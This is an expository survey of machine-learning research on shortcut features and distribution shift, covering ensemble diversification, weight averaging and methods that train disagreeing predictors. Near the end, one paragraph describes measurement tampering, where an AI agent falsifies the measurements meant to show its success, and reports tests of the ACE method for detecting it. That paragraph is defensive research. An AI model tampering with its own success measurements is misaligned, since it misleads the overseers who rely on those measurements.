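The designers of these experiments know which feature is the shortcut because they put it there. Nobody can list all the features in natural images and text, and measures such as the number of straight pieces in a boundary have no clear equivalent there. Hermann and colleagues came closer to practice by using photographs, but they still chose one background property and controlled how often it agreed with the label. These experiments show that networks can overuse an available feature, but they do not measure how often deployed models do so.

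Toy tasks also tend to use an intended feature that predicts the label perfectly. When that feature is noisy, as in Colored MNIST, a remedy for gradient starvation or large margins would not stop the model from relying on the more predictive shortcut. The mechanisms also do not reduce to a single one. Nagarajan and colleagues show that linear models ignore the shortcut in their simplest tasks when both skews are absent, but they expect deep networks to fail in many other ways on real tasks.

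None of these mechanisms depends on causal direction. Gradient descent favors features that are large, simple or frequent, whether they are causes, effects or neither. If the cause is a clean number in one column of a table and the shortcut is a faint texture in an image, gradient descent favors the cause.

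## When relying on many shortcuts is safer than relying on a few

Gradient descent tends to concentrate on a few easy features, and developers often can't tell which features are invariant. They may still be able to limit the errors that shortcuts cause by diversifying, which means making a predictor rely on so many shortcuts that no single one determines its output. The simplest way to diversify is to use an ensemble, which combines several separately trained models. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of when this works.

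### How two wrong models can average to a right answer

Suppose the task is to tell dogs, cows and camels apart. The animal's shape is an invariant feature. In the training photographs, the dogs are black and stand on floors, the cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and the camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One model uses shape and background, and another uses shape and fur. Both classify the training photographs correctly. At test, a brown dog stands on grass, and the models give these scores:

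| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | **0.6** | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | **0.6** |
| Average of the two | **0.4** | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Averaging the two models gives the right answer even though each is wrong on its own. Shape favors the correct class in both models, while the two shortcuts favor different wrong classes, so averaging weakens the effect of each shortcut.

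This exact effect needs at least three classes. With only two, if both models score the wrong class higher, their average does too. A two-class ensemble can help only on examples where one model is right by a larger margin than the other is wrong.

### Counting the errors

Lin and colleagues turn the example into a model with three equally common classes. Invariant features always indicate the right class. In a new environment, each shortcut's link to a given class breaks with probability p, independently of the other shortcuts. When a link breaks, the shortcut takes one of its three training values at random, so it still indicates the right class a third of the time. Overall, a shortcut indicates the right class with probability 1 − 2p/3 and each wrong class with probability p/3. At p = 0.9, these probabilities are 40, 30 and 30 percent.

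The features contain very little noise, and training gives equal weight to every feature a model uses. Each feature therefore adds one point to the class it indicates, and the model picks the class with the most points, breaking ties at random.

Consider a model with two invariant features and three shortcuts. The right class always has at least two points. The model is wrong if all three shortcuts indicate the same wrong class, which has probability 2(p/3)³. If two shortcuts indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other, there is a tie, which has probability 6(p/3)³. The expected error is therefore

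2(p/3)³ + ½ × 6(p/3)³ = 5p³/27

At p = 0.9, this is 13.5 percent. Lin and colleagues' first proposition gives p³/9 instead, or 8.1 percent, but that counts only the ties. Their proof gives 5p³/27, and the error in their simulation was 13.4 percent.

Averaging this model with another that has two invariant features and three different shortcuts lowers the expected error to 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729, or 2.7 percent at p = 0.9. The right class now has at least four points, so even a tie requires at least four of the six shortcuts to indicate the same wrong class.

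The same counting method distinguishes between the possible reasons for the improvement. The last three rows of this table are not in the paper but follow from its assumptions.

| Predictor, at p = 0.9 | Points from invariant features | Points from shortcuts | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 2 | 3 shortcuts, 1 point each | 13.5% |
| Two models with different shortcuts | 4 | 6 shortcuts, 1 point each | 2.7% |
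| Two models with the same shortcuts | 4 | 3 shortcuts, 2 points each | 13.5% |
| One model with three extra shortcuts | 2 | 6 shortcuts, 1 point each | 19.4% |
| Invariant features only | 2 | None | 0% |

The ensemble helps because it spreads the same share of its total weight over twice as many shortcuts. Giving one model three more shortcuts makes it worse, because shortcuts then supply a larger share of the points. A model that used only its two invariant features would make no errors, so the ensemble improves only on models that already rely on shortcuts.

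An ensemble still helps when there are only two classes, even though two wrong models can't average to a right answer. If a broken shortcut is equally likely to indicate either class, the same counting gives an error of 9.1 percent for one model and 3.9 percent for an ensemble of two.

### How many shortcuts, and how much overlap

For a model with n_v invariant features and n_s shortcuts, Lin and colleagues show that accuracy rises with the score

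((1 − p)n_s + n_v) / √n_s

The numerator is the right class's expected lead over a given wrong class. Each invariant feature adds 1 to this lead, and each shortcut adds 1 − p on average, the difference between 1 − 2p/3 and p/3. The denominator reflects how much the lead varies because the shortcuts break at random. The typical size of this variation grows with the square root of the number of shortcuts.

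Averaging the outputs of two models adds their numerators. If the models have the same number of shortcuts and share none of them, the denominator grows only by a factor of √2, so the average of two equally good models scores √2 times as high as either model alone. Shared shortcuts increase the denominator further. The formula does not depend on whether the models use the same invariant features.

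The table gives scores at p = 0.9.

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| One model with 5 invariant features and 20 shortcuts | 1.57 |
| Two such models, no shortcuts in common | 2.21 |
| Two such models, half their shortcuts in common | 1.81 |
| Two such models, all their shortcuts in common | 1.57 |
| One such model and a partner with 20 other shortcuts and no invariant features | 1.42 |
| One model with 5 invariant features and 50 shortcuts | 1.41 |
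| One model with 5 invariant features and 125 shortcuts | 1.57 |
| One model with 5 invariant features and 5 shortcuts | 2.46 |

A score of 1.57 corresponds to an accuracy of about 94 percent. Adding a partner with no invariant features lowers the score, but adding one with 20 new shortcuts and a single invariant feature raises it slightly, to 1.58. So a partner can be much weaker than the original model and still be worth including, as long as it makes different mistakes.

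The last three rows concern a single model that gains or loses shortcuts. Lin and colleagues don't derive a threshold for this case, but their formula implies one. The score equals (1 − p)√n_s + n_v/√n_s. Its derivative with respect to n_s is positive only when

n_s > n_v / (1 − p)

Each additional shortcut lowers the score until the model reaches this number, and raises it after that. With five invariant features and p = 0.9, the threshold is 50. A model with 20 shortcuts would get worse until it had 50, and would need more than 125 to exceed its original score. At p = 0.5, the threshold is only 10, so the same model would improve with the first shortcut added. At p = 1, a shortcut carries no information in the new environment, so adding shortcuts never helps.

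The threshold applies when each new shortcut gets as much weight as the old ones. If the total weight on shortcuts stays fixed, spreading it across more of them always helps in this model, because the expected lead stays the same and the variation shrinks. The ensemble improves on its members for this reason. This also suggests that a developer who can limit a model's total reliance on shortcuts has less reason to worry about how many there are.

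Removing shortcuts is still better than relying on many of them. The score grows without limit as n_s approaches zero, and counting shows that a model with fewer shortcuts than invariant features never makes an error. A model with five invariant features and many shortcuts would need 500 of them to match the score of a model with five of each. The theory is therefore consistent with the case for invariant features, and it describes what to do when nobody can isolate them.

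Lin and colleagues average performance over random shifts, whereas the guarantee for causal predictors concerns worst-case risk. No matter how many shortcuts an ensemble uses, there is a possible environment in which they all indicate the same wrong class. If the shortcuts outnumber the invariant features, accuracy in that environment is zero. Diversification makes such an environment unlikely but does not improve the worst case.

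### When shortcuts fail together

These results depend on shortcuts breaking independently and in random directions. But shortcuts often share a source. In chest scans, the position of the metal token, the make of the scanner and the cropping of the images all depend on the hospital, so a move to a new hospital could change all three at once.

Relying on many shortcuts can keep most of its benefit even when they all fail at the same time. Suppose that, with probability 0.9, all the shortcuts break together, but each then takes its own random value. The model with two invariant features and three shortcuts has an expected error of 16.7 percent, and the ensemble of two models has 4.3 percent.

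The benefit disappears if the broken shortcuts all indicate the same class. When that class is wrong, the single model has three points for it against two for the right class, and the ensemble has six against four, so both are wrong. This happens 60 percent of the time at p = 0.9. A new hospital would produce this kind of failure if its token, scanner and cropping all resembled those of a training hospital with many pneumonia cases.

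A systematic reversal is worse, because then an ensemble can be less accurate than its members. Suppose each shortcut now indicates one particular wrong class with probability r and otherwise the right class. The right class's expected lead is n_v + (1 − 2r)n_s. For a model with five invariant features and 20 shortcuts, the lead is negative once r exceeds 0.625. At r = 0.8, the model's error is 96.8 percent. An ensemble of two such models with different shortcuts has an error of 99.5 percent, because averaging removes the random variation that occasionally produced a right answer.

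With two classes, as in most diagnostic tasks, all the shortcuts that are wrong about an example point to the same wrong class, so it matters even more whether shortcuts fail independently. For a developer, asking what could change the shortcuts is therefore more useful than counting them, because twenty shortcuts that depend on the hospital may offer less protection than three with unrelated causes.

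### Experiments with colored patches

Lin and colleagues tested the theory on MultiColorMNIST, a ten-class version of Colored MNIST in which each image contains a handwritten digit and 32 colored patches. In training, the color of every patch matches the digit. At test, each patch independently takes a random color with probability p. The researchers trained pairs of small networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and averaged each pair's outputs.

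At p = 0.70, the individual networks had accuracies of 71.1 and 71.8 percent, and the ensemble reached 78.6 percent. At p = 0.90, the networks had accuracies of 26.0 and 26.6 percent, and the ensemble reached 29.3 percent. Blacking out one patch at a time showed that each network depended on a different subset of the patches and that the ensemble depended on more of them.

They also built SingleColorMNIST, where all 32 patches have the same color and therefore amount to one shortcut. In a further set of runs, they varied the number of networks in the ensemble:

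| Data set | p | 1 network | 2 networks | 16 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiColorMNIST | 0.70 | 71.7% | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| MultiColorMNIST | 0.90 | 26.7% | 29.9% | 34.5% |
| SingleColorMNIST | 0.70 | 37.4% | 37.3% | 37.4% |
| SingleColorMNIST | 0.90 | 19.3% | 19.2% | 19.2% |

On SingleColorMNIST, averaging 16 networks worked no better than using one, apparently because the networks had learned only color. A rule that used only color would have an accuracy of 1 − 0.9p, since a random color is still right one time in ten. This is 37 percent at p = 0.70 and 19 percent at p = 0.90, almost exactly what the networks scored.

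Ensembling improved accuracy on MultiColorMNIST but left it well below what was possible. At p = 0.70, choosing the digit that the most patches indicated would be right more than 95 percent of the time. An ensemble of 16 networks scored 86.8 percent, which suggests that it still weighted the patches unevenly. The last doubling, from 8 to 16 networks, added only about one percentage point at either value of p. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) reports similar diminishing returns from a related technique, averaging several sets of weights on the training examples. Averaging reduced prediction error under distribution shift for each reweighting method in its experiments on real data, but using more than ten sets made almost no further difference.

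MultiColorMNIST also makes it unusually easy to get a diverse ensemble. Its patches are equally predictive and about equally available, so small differences in the starting weights can determine which ones a network learns. When one shortcut is much easier to learn than the rest, separately trained networks tend to learn the same one. Combining Shah and colleagues' four image networks in an ensemble would have gained little, because all four ignored the vehicles.

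Sharing parts of a network makes overlap more likely. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) considers ensembles whose members share one frozen network and differ only in their final classifiers. Because all the classifiers receive the same features, labels and training objective, they can make highly correlated predictions even though their weights differ. The paper therefore adds an objective that trains them to disagree outside the training distribution, an approach that other papers also study.

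Some evidence suggests that the benefit extends to language. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that ensembles of small language models outperform larger single models on out-of-distribution data. But attempts to diversify ensembles by training only on difficult examples either led to the same solutions as ordinary random ensembles or ran into spurious correlations. The main question for ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, is also whether their members fail independently.

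### Averaging outputs and averaging weights

The ensembles described so far average their models' outputs, which requires running every model. Weight averaging instead averages each parameter across the models to produce a single network. It usually works only for models that started from the same pre-trained network. If two networks started from different random weights, their average often does little better than guessing.

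Lin and colleagues studied WiSE-FT, a popular weight-averaging method. It starts from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions and can classify images without further training. Developers fine-tune a copy of CLIP on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, and then average the weights of the original and the copy. The researchers compared accuracy on ImageNet with average accuracy on five variants, which include sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual poses. They also tested BANG, their own modification of WiSE-FT.

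| Model | ImageNet | Average of five variants |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| BANG | 81.6% | 64.9% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 13 points and lowered it on the variants by about four. The averaged network was more accurate than either parent on both ImageNet and the variants. It was right on many images from the variants that both parents got wrong, such as the brown dog. Both parents were right and the average wrong on only about 0.5 percent of each data set.

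The theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't establish that diverse shortcuts caused the gain. Nobody knows which of CLIP's features are shortcuts, and combining different invariant features could also correct errors. Lin and colleagues include pictures of the image regions each network relies on, which show that the parent networks use different features. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much a model uses invariant or spurious features on real data.

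Their theory also suggests why weight averaging often outperforms output averaging under distribution shift. They treat a network as two stages, one that selects features and one that weights them. Averaging the parameters combines both stages, so a feature that both models use is twice as strong in each stage and counts four times as much as a feature that only one model uses. In output averaging, it counts twice as much. Weight averaging therefore helps if the shared features are mostly invariant and hurts if they are mostly shortcuts.

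The size of the effect depends on how many features the models share. In one simulation, two models each had five invariant features and 20 shortcuts, with four of the invariant features and one of the shortcuts in common. Output averaging had an accuracy of 98.9 percent, and weight averaging 99.9 percent. If such models shared ten shortcuts and no invariant features, the formulas would give a score of 1.81 for output averaging and 1.19 for weight averaging, and the weight-averaged model would be worse than either model alone. When the models share no features, the two methods give identical predictions.

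Lin and colleagues conjecture that real models usually share more of their invariant features than of their shortcuts, because there are fewer invariant features to choose from. They first tested this by applying the same pair of CLIP networks to four data sets on places, cars, textures and food, whose classes differ from ImageNet's. Fine-tuning on ImageNet should teach the networks few invariant features for these tasks, so they should have fewer in common. Weight averaging beat output averaging on the ImageNet variants but not on the four other data sets, which fits the conjecture.

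An ensemble also loses its advantage if one member is much more confident than the others. In the example with two invariant features and three shortcuts per model, suppose each point from one model counts more than five times as much as a point from the other. The second model then only breaks the first model's ties, and the ensemble's expected error at p = 0.9 rises from 2.7 to 6.5 percent.

WiSE-FT has this problem. On one variant, ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned network was 37 percent accurate but on average more than 70 percent confident. BANG makes the network less confident during fine-tuning, either by using targets less certain than "100 percent dog" or by training on blends of two images and their labels. The version in the table does both.

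Part of BANG's gain could come from better fine-tuning, since the same techniques raised the fine-tuned network's own average on the variants from 53.8 to 56.6 percent. To check this, the researchers kept the ordinary fine-tuned network and reduced its share in the weight average, which raised accuracy from 63.0 to 64.1 percent. This supports the explanation based on confidence. But they chose the best share separately for each variant, using the variants themselves, so a developer who hadn't seen the new environment might gain less.

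### Recalibrating shortcuts in the new environment

An ensemble uses its shortcuts the same way wherever it is deployed. If the correlation between color and the label reverses in a new environment, it would be better to reverse how the model uses color, but this normally requires labeled examples from that environment. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) shows that unlabeled examples can be enough if the developer already has a predictor based on invariant features, which the paper calls stable. Its method, Stable Feature Boosting, uses that predictor's outputs as substitute labels.

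In the test environment of Colored MNIST, shape gives the right label 75 percent of the time. Suppose that the two labels are equally common, that red usually meant a high digit in training, and that only 10 percent of red images now have the label "high". The developer doesn't know this last figure, but can apply the shape rule to the unlabeled red images. It will call this fraction of them high:

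0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.30

The figure of 30 percent is too close to one half because the shape rule makes mistakes. If its accuracy is a for both labels, the correction is

true fraction = (observed fraction − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

Here, this gives (0.30 − 0.25)/0.50 = 0.10, which is correct, so the developer now knows that red indicates a low digit with 90 percent accuracy. Finally, the method adds the log-odds from shape and color, then subtracts the log-odds of the label's base rate to avoid counting it twice. The combined predictor is right 90 percent of the time, although the shape rule that supplied its substitute labels is right only 75 percent of the time.

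In principle, any stable predictor that does better than chance is enough. A weak one requires more unlabeled data because the correction divides by a small number, which magnifies sampling errors. The stable predictor must also be calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. Calibration makes it possible to estimate the predictor's accuracy in the new environment without labels and to combine its predictions correctly with those from color.

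The most restrictive condition is that the stable and unstable features must be independent given the label, within each environment. In Colored MNIST, images with the same label must be equally likely to be red whether the shape rule classifies them correctly or not. Otherwise, the rule's mistakes would distort the method's estimate of how well color predicts the label. If color followed the digit's shape, for instance, the substitute labels would match color perfectly, and the method would treat color as always right when it is right only 75 percent of the time.

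An example from Eastwood and colleagues shows that the method needs some such condition. Let the stable feature S and the unstable feature U be independent coin flips with values 0 and 1. In one world, the label is 1 only when S = 1 and U = 1. In another, it is 1 only when S = 1 and U = 0. Both worlds have the same unlabeled data and the same relation between S and the label, but U relates to the label in opposite ways. No procedure that uses only the unlabeled data and the stable relation can therefore distinguish the two worlds.

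Eastwood and colleagues suggest using the method to add features that weren't available in training. For example, a model could learn to use new, unlabeled glucose readings from the predictions of a stable diabetes predictor based on age and genetics. The independence condition would fail, though, if glucose also changed with age among people with the same diabetes status.

On Colored MNIST, ordinary ERM had a test accuracy of 27.9 percent and IRM 69.7 percent. Stable Feature Boosting had 70.6 percent before adapting to the test environment and 88.1 percent afterwards, close to the 89.9 percent of a network trained on labeled test data. As the correlation between color and label changed from one extreme to the other, ERM's accuracy fell from 97.5 to 7.6 percent, while Stable Feature Boosting never fell below 68 percent and was nearly perfect at both extremes. These results are somewhat optimistic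 because the experiments, like earlier work, used labeled data from the test environment to choose some training settings.

The method also worked in some cases where its assumptions were doubtful or false. On a synthetic data set that violated the independence condition, it reached 88.6 percent accuracy, compared with 69.6 percent for IRM. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may have been weak in the test environment, or that a less demanding condition is enough. On PACS, which tests whether a model can recognize objects in a new style of image, the method was best or tied for best in three of four styles. On sketches, the hardest style, it scored 71.8 percent and ERM scored 65.4 percent.

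Stable Feature Boosting performed about the same as ERM and IRM on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals in which the task is to detect tumors. It scored 90.3 percent on the test hospital, while ERM and IRM both scored 90.2 percent. The researchers argue that their method can help only where enforcing stability improves on ERM, which it did not do here. Tuning made a much larger difference. A lower learning rate and earlier stopping improved ERM and IRM by about 20 percentage points each over previously published results.

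## Tests of methods that train several different predictors

Averaging separately trained models helps little when one shortcut is so easy that every model learns it. Some methods therefore train several predictors to fit the same labels and add a loss term that encourages each to use different features from the others. The developer then chooses one predictor using a little extra information, such as a few labeled examples from the new environment.

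These methods are mainly meant for complete correlation, where the training data can't show which feature is intended. If one predictor uses the shortcut and another uses the intended feature, a few labels may be enough to tell which is which.

### Two losses that reward disagreement

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of a data set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that looks at the animal and one that looks at the background both fit these photographs perfectly, but they disagree about a cow in the desert. The method, DivDis, needs unlabeled photographs from the target environment that include such cases. It trains one network with several heads, which are separate final classifiers on top of shared layers, and minimizes the sum of three terms:

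- the training error of every head
- λ₁ × the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the target data
- λ₂ × the distance between each head's overall mix of predictions and the expected mix of labels

Mutual information measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. If P(a, b) is the fraction of target examples on which head 1 predicts a and head 2 predicts b, it equals

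sum over a and b of P(a, b) × log[P(a, b) / (P₁(a) × P₂(b))]

This is zero when the two predictions are independent. Lee and colleagues aim for independence because a head that always predicts the opposite of another head still uses the same feature. The third term keeps a head from giving every target example the same label.

D-BAT, the method that Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) propose in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate models one after another. The first is an ordinary model. The second fits the training labels and also minimizes this quantity on the unlabeled examples:

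−log[p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0)]

Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to label 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models disagree if each draws its label independently. Pagliardini and colleagues analyze a simple case with two binary features that both equal the label in training. They prove that if the first model uses one feature, and the unlabeled data contain the feature combinations missing from the training data, the best second model uses only the other feature.

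Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on standard data sets from which they had removed every training example that broke the correlation between the label and the shortcut. In the Waterbirds-CC training data, the background always matches the type of bird. In their first CelebA-CC task, the label is whether a person's mouth is slightly open, and the shortcut is lipstick. In MultiNLI-CC, the label is how two sentences are related, and negation words are the shortcut for "contradiction". The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where the model does worst.

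| Method | Waterbirds-CC | CelebA-CC | MultiNLI-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| ERM | 7.0% | 57.0% | 22.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5% | 51.2% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 71.5% |

DivDis has an advantage in this comparison because the other methods don't use unlabeled target data. Just Train Twice and Group DRO have a further disadvantage, since they work by giving more weight to counterexamples and these training sets have none. An ordinary ensemble of two models is a better control. When the researchers used target labels to choose between the two models, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC was 36.0 percent. Training the heads to disagree therefore accounts for most of the gain.

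D-BAT also did well when the shortcut and the label were completely correlated. On a ten-class Colored MNIST in which color always matched the digit, ERM's test accuracy was 12.3 percent and D-BAT's was 90.2 percent. On images that joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck, ERM scored 50.0 percent and D-BAT 73.3 percent. D-BAT's score fell to 58.0 percent when the unlabeled photographs showed frogs, cats and other objects instead.

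The results on natural data are less convincing. On Office-Home, which has pictures of household and office objects in several styles, D-BAT's best single model scored 51.1 percent and ERM scored 50.4 percent. On the Camelyon17 tumor images, D-BAT scored 93.1 percent with unlabeled images from the test hospital and 88.8 percent with unlabeled images from another hospital, while DivDis scored 90.4 percent and ERM 80.3 percent. However, in the experiments with Stable Feature Boosting, ERM reached 90.2 percent on the test hospital with careful tuning alone, so much of the apparent gain may come from a weak baseline.

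Pagliardini and colleagues also describe how the method can create a new shortcut. If the unlabeled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second model can use the same feature as the first model on the training images and reverse its predictions on the unlabeled ones. It then disagrees with the first model without learning anything new.

### How often the features disagree

Both losses make an assumption about the disagreement rate, the fraction of target examples on which the shortcut and the intended feature indicate different labels. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the mix rate and proposes a loss, ACE, that requires only a lower bound on it.

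To see the difference, suppose that one head has learned the intended feature and the other the shortcut, which is the desired outcome. Suppose also that both heads are always 99 percent confident, that the labels are balanced, and that the two kinds of disagreement are equally common. The formulas then give these penalties, using natural logarithms:

| Loss | Disagreement rate 0.1 | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1.0 |
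|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis (mutual information) | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| D-BAT | 3.53 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ACE with a lower bound of 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The scales differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row. DivDis penalizes the desired pair unless the features are independent in the target data, and D-BAT penalizes it unless they always disagree. ACE penalizes it heavily only when the assumed bound is too high. Daniels and colleagues prove general versions of these results for two heads.

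A low penalty for the right pair is necessary, but it isn't enough to find that pair. Ordinary training has no disagreement penalty, so it doesn't penalize the right pair, but it doesn't help find it. A bound far below the true rate also avoids penalizing the right pair but gives the heads little guidance.

### The ACE loss step by step

With two heads and two labels, there are two disagreement groups. In group (0,1), head 1 predicts 0 and head 2 predicts 1. In group (1,0), the predictions are reversed. By default, ACE divides the lower bound equally between the groups. With a bound of 0.5 and a batch of four unlabeled images, each group's target is at least a quarter of the batch, or one image.

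| Image | Head 1's probability of label 1 | Head 2's probability of label 1 | Probability of group (0,1) | Probability of group (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.70 | **0.42** | 0.12 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.12 | **0.42** |

ACE first multiplies the heads' probabilities to find how likely each image is to belong to each group. For image A and group (0,1), this is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. It then selects the k most likely images for each group. Here k is 1, so it selects A for (0,1) and D for (1,0). ACE treats these groups as labels, so on image A it trains head 1 toward 0 and head 2 toward 1, with a loss of −log 0.60 − log 0.70 = 0.87. Images B and C add nothing to this part of the loss. Finally, ACE adds the ordinary loss of both heads on the labeled data, updates the network, and repeats the selection on the next batch.

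The heads therefore become more confident where they already disagree most, and they can agree elsewhere. To avoid acting on early, unreliable disagreements, ACE raises the bound gradually from zero during training.

The equal division between groups can be badly wrong. In the version of CelebA that Daniels and colleagues used, 98 percent of the disagreements were of one kind. For such data, they rank all combinations of image and group in a single list and select from the top. The choice between the two versions of the loss significantly affected the results, so developers need some idea of how balanced the disagreements are.

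### How ACE, DivDis and D-BAT compare

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six data sets with complete correlation: a two-dimensional toy problem, two sets of images that join a digit to a second picture, and versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They set the disagreement rate in the target data to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Each method trained two heads, and its score was the average of its accuracies on the intended feature and the shortcut.

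With a bound of 0.1, ACE was the best method at a rate of 0.1 but became worse as the rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it was the best method at rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates. DivDis had its best results at a rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, and both did worse as the rate moved away from those values, as the theory predicts. D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every rate, probably because the two features in some data sets are about equally simple. Its first model then uses a mixture of both, so training a second model to disagree with it doesn't isolate either feature.

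The researchers also ran the methods on the original Waterbirds data, which contain some counterexamples.

| Method | Average accuracy on birds | Average accuracy on backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

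ACE's lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is smaller than the standard deviation across DivDis's runs (8.1 points). ACE's lead on backgrounds is much clearer. When the second head trained on background labels instead of bird labels, D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose to 89.6 percent, which supports the explanation that its first model had learned a mixture.

Another experiment tested ACE on measurement tampering, in which an AI agent falsifies the measurements that are supposed to show whether it succeeded. ACE trained small language models to distinguish real successes from fake ones, using trusted examples with accurate measurements and unlabeled examples in which about 10 percent of the apparent successes were fake. Because tampering only makes failures look like successes, ACE used only one of the two disagreement groups. The score was AUROC, the probability that a random real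 success ranks above a random fake one. On one benchmark, ACE came within 0.01 of the best method, which looks for measurements that contradict one another and scored 0.985. On the other, ACE beat the simpler baselines, while the best method scored 0.961. ACE doesn't need contradictory measurements, so it might still work against an agent whose tampering leaves no contradictions.

Daniels and colleagues name two main limitations. The first is that the method is sensitive to the lower bound. They suggest training with many different bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably raise the loss on held-out data. This gave a strong signal on the synthetic images and a moderate one on the real images, but they chose the cutoff using the true rates and test results. The second is that heads can fit the training labels but disagree because of a feature unrelated to the task. The evidence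 comes from the method's developers, some of them at Aligned AI, which partly funded the work. A patent on ACE is pending.

### Doing without unlabeled target data

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train diverse models on the labeled data alone by penalizing pairs whose input gradients point in the same direction. An input gradient measures how a model's top class score would change if each part of its input changed slightly. For a linear model it is the vector of weights, so two linear models that use entirely different features have gradients with a dot product of zero and receive no penalty.

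The reason for comparing gradients is that a model's prediction near a training example is roughly

prediction at the training example + displacement × gradient

Training makes the first term the same for every model. Their gradients differ, so their predictions diverge as inputs move away from the training data.

Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four small images, each of which was enough to predict the label. In five runs of 32 models each, ordinary models used only the handwritten digit. With the penalty, every run of 32 produced models that used each of the other parts. Lee and colleagues later compared the method with DivDis on the same task. The table gives the best accuracy of any model or head when only one part of the collage was informative.

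| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with only that part informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 separate models | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models with shared layers | 99.7% | 50.8% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |

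DivDis had the advantage of unlabeled collages whose parts varied independently. The gradient penalty did about as well as DivDis with separate models but failed when the models shared most of their layers. It also failed on everything except the digit when Lee and colleagues doubled the images' width and height. DivDis didn't, perhaps because it compares predictions, whose number doesn't grow with image size.

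Input gradients have another weakness when two features occupy the same pixels, as an object's color and shape do. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Bias Mitigation via Ensemble Diversity Using Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, therefore return to comparing predictions, but they generate the unlabeled images. Their method, DiffDiv, trains a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise, on the same correlated data as the classifiers. The classifiers then learn to disagree on the generated images.

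This can work only if the diffusion model produces combinations of features that were absent from its training images. In one data set of simple objects, color, orientation, scale and shape each identified which of three classes an object belonged to, so the training images contained only 3 of the 81 possible combinations. Early in training, the model generated many new combinations, but the images were poor. Late in training, the images were nearly perfect but seldom contained new combinations. In between, the images were recognizable and included a useful number of new combinations, such as a green heart. The researchers generated about 100,000 images at various stages and used them to train ensembles of 100 networks. They report that these ensembles were about as diverse as those trained with real unlabeled data, and that this diversity was enough to remove the dependence on the main shortcuts.

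DiffDiv doesn't require collecting target data, but a developer has to know when to stop training the diffusion model. Scimeca and colleagues measured the share of new combinations with a classifier trained on the full, uncorrelated data set. A developer facing complete correlation wouldn't have that data set. A diffusion model also may not separate the features that matter in more complicated images.

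### Why diversity alone is not enough

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues made the strongest criticism of these methods in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023). They studied DivDis and D-BAT two years before ACE. They assumed that the developer always chooses the best available predictor, so any failure had to come from the training stage.

They found the same sensitivity to the disagreement rate. On images that joined a digit to a car or truck, D-BAT did best when the features always disagreed, and DivDis did best when they disagreed half the time. At other rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 points, and tuning the penalty's strength or training more predictors didn't recover the lost accuracy.

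They also prove that a large and diverse set of predictors may contain no good one. Suppose there are two target examples, both with the correct label 0. Three predictors could label them 01, 10 and 11. Any two of these predictors agree on at most one example, yet none gets more than one right. In general, for n target examples, there can be 2n − 1 predictors that pairwise agree on at most half of the examples and are all no better than guessing. The success of the two or three predictors that developers train in practice must therefore be partly due to the network's bias toward meaningful features.

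Benoit and colleagues ran both methods with several architectures and kinds of pretraining. The best choice beat the second-best by 10 to 20 points, and no choice was best on both Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home. Accuracy on ImageNet didn't reliably predict which network would work.

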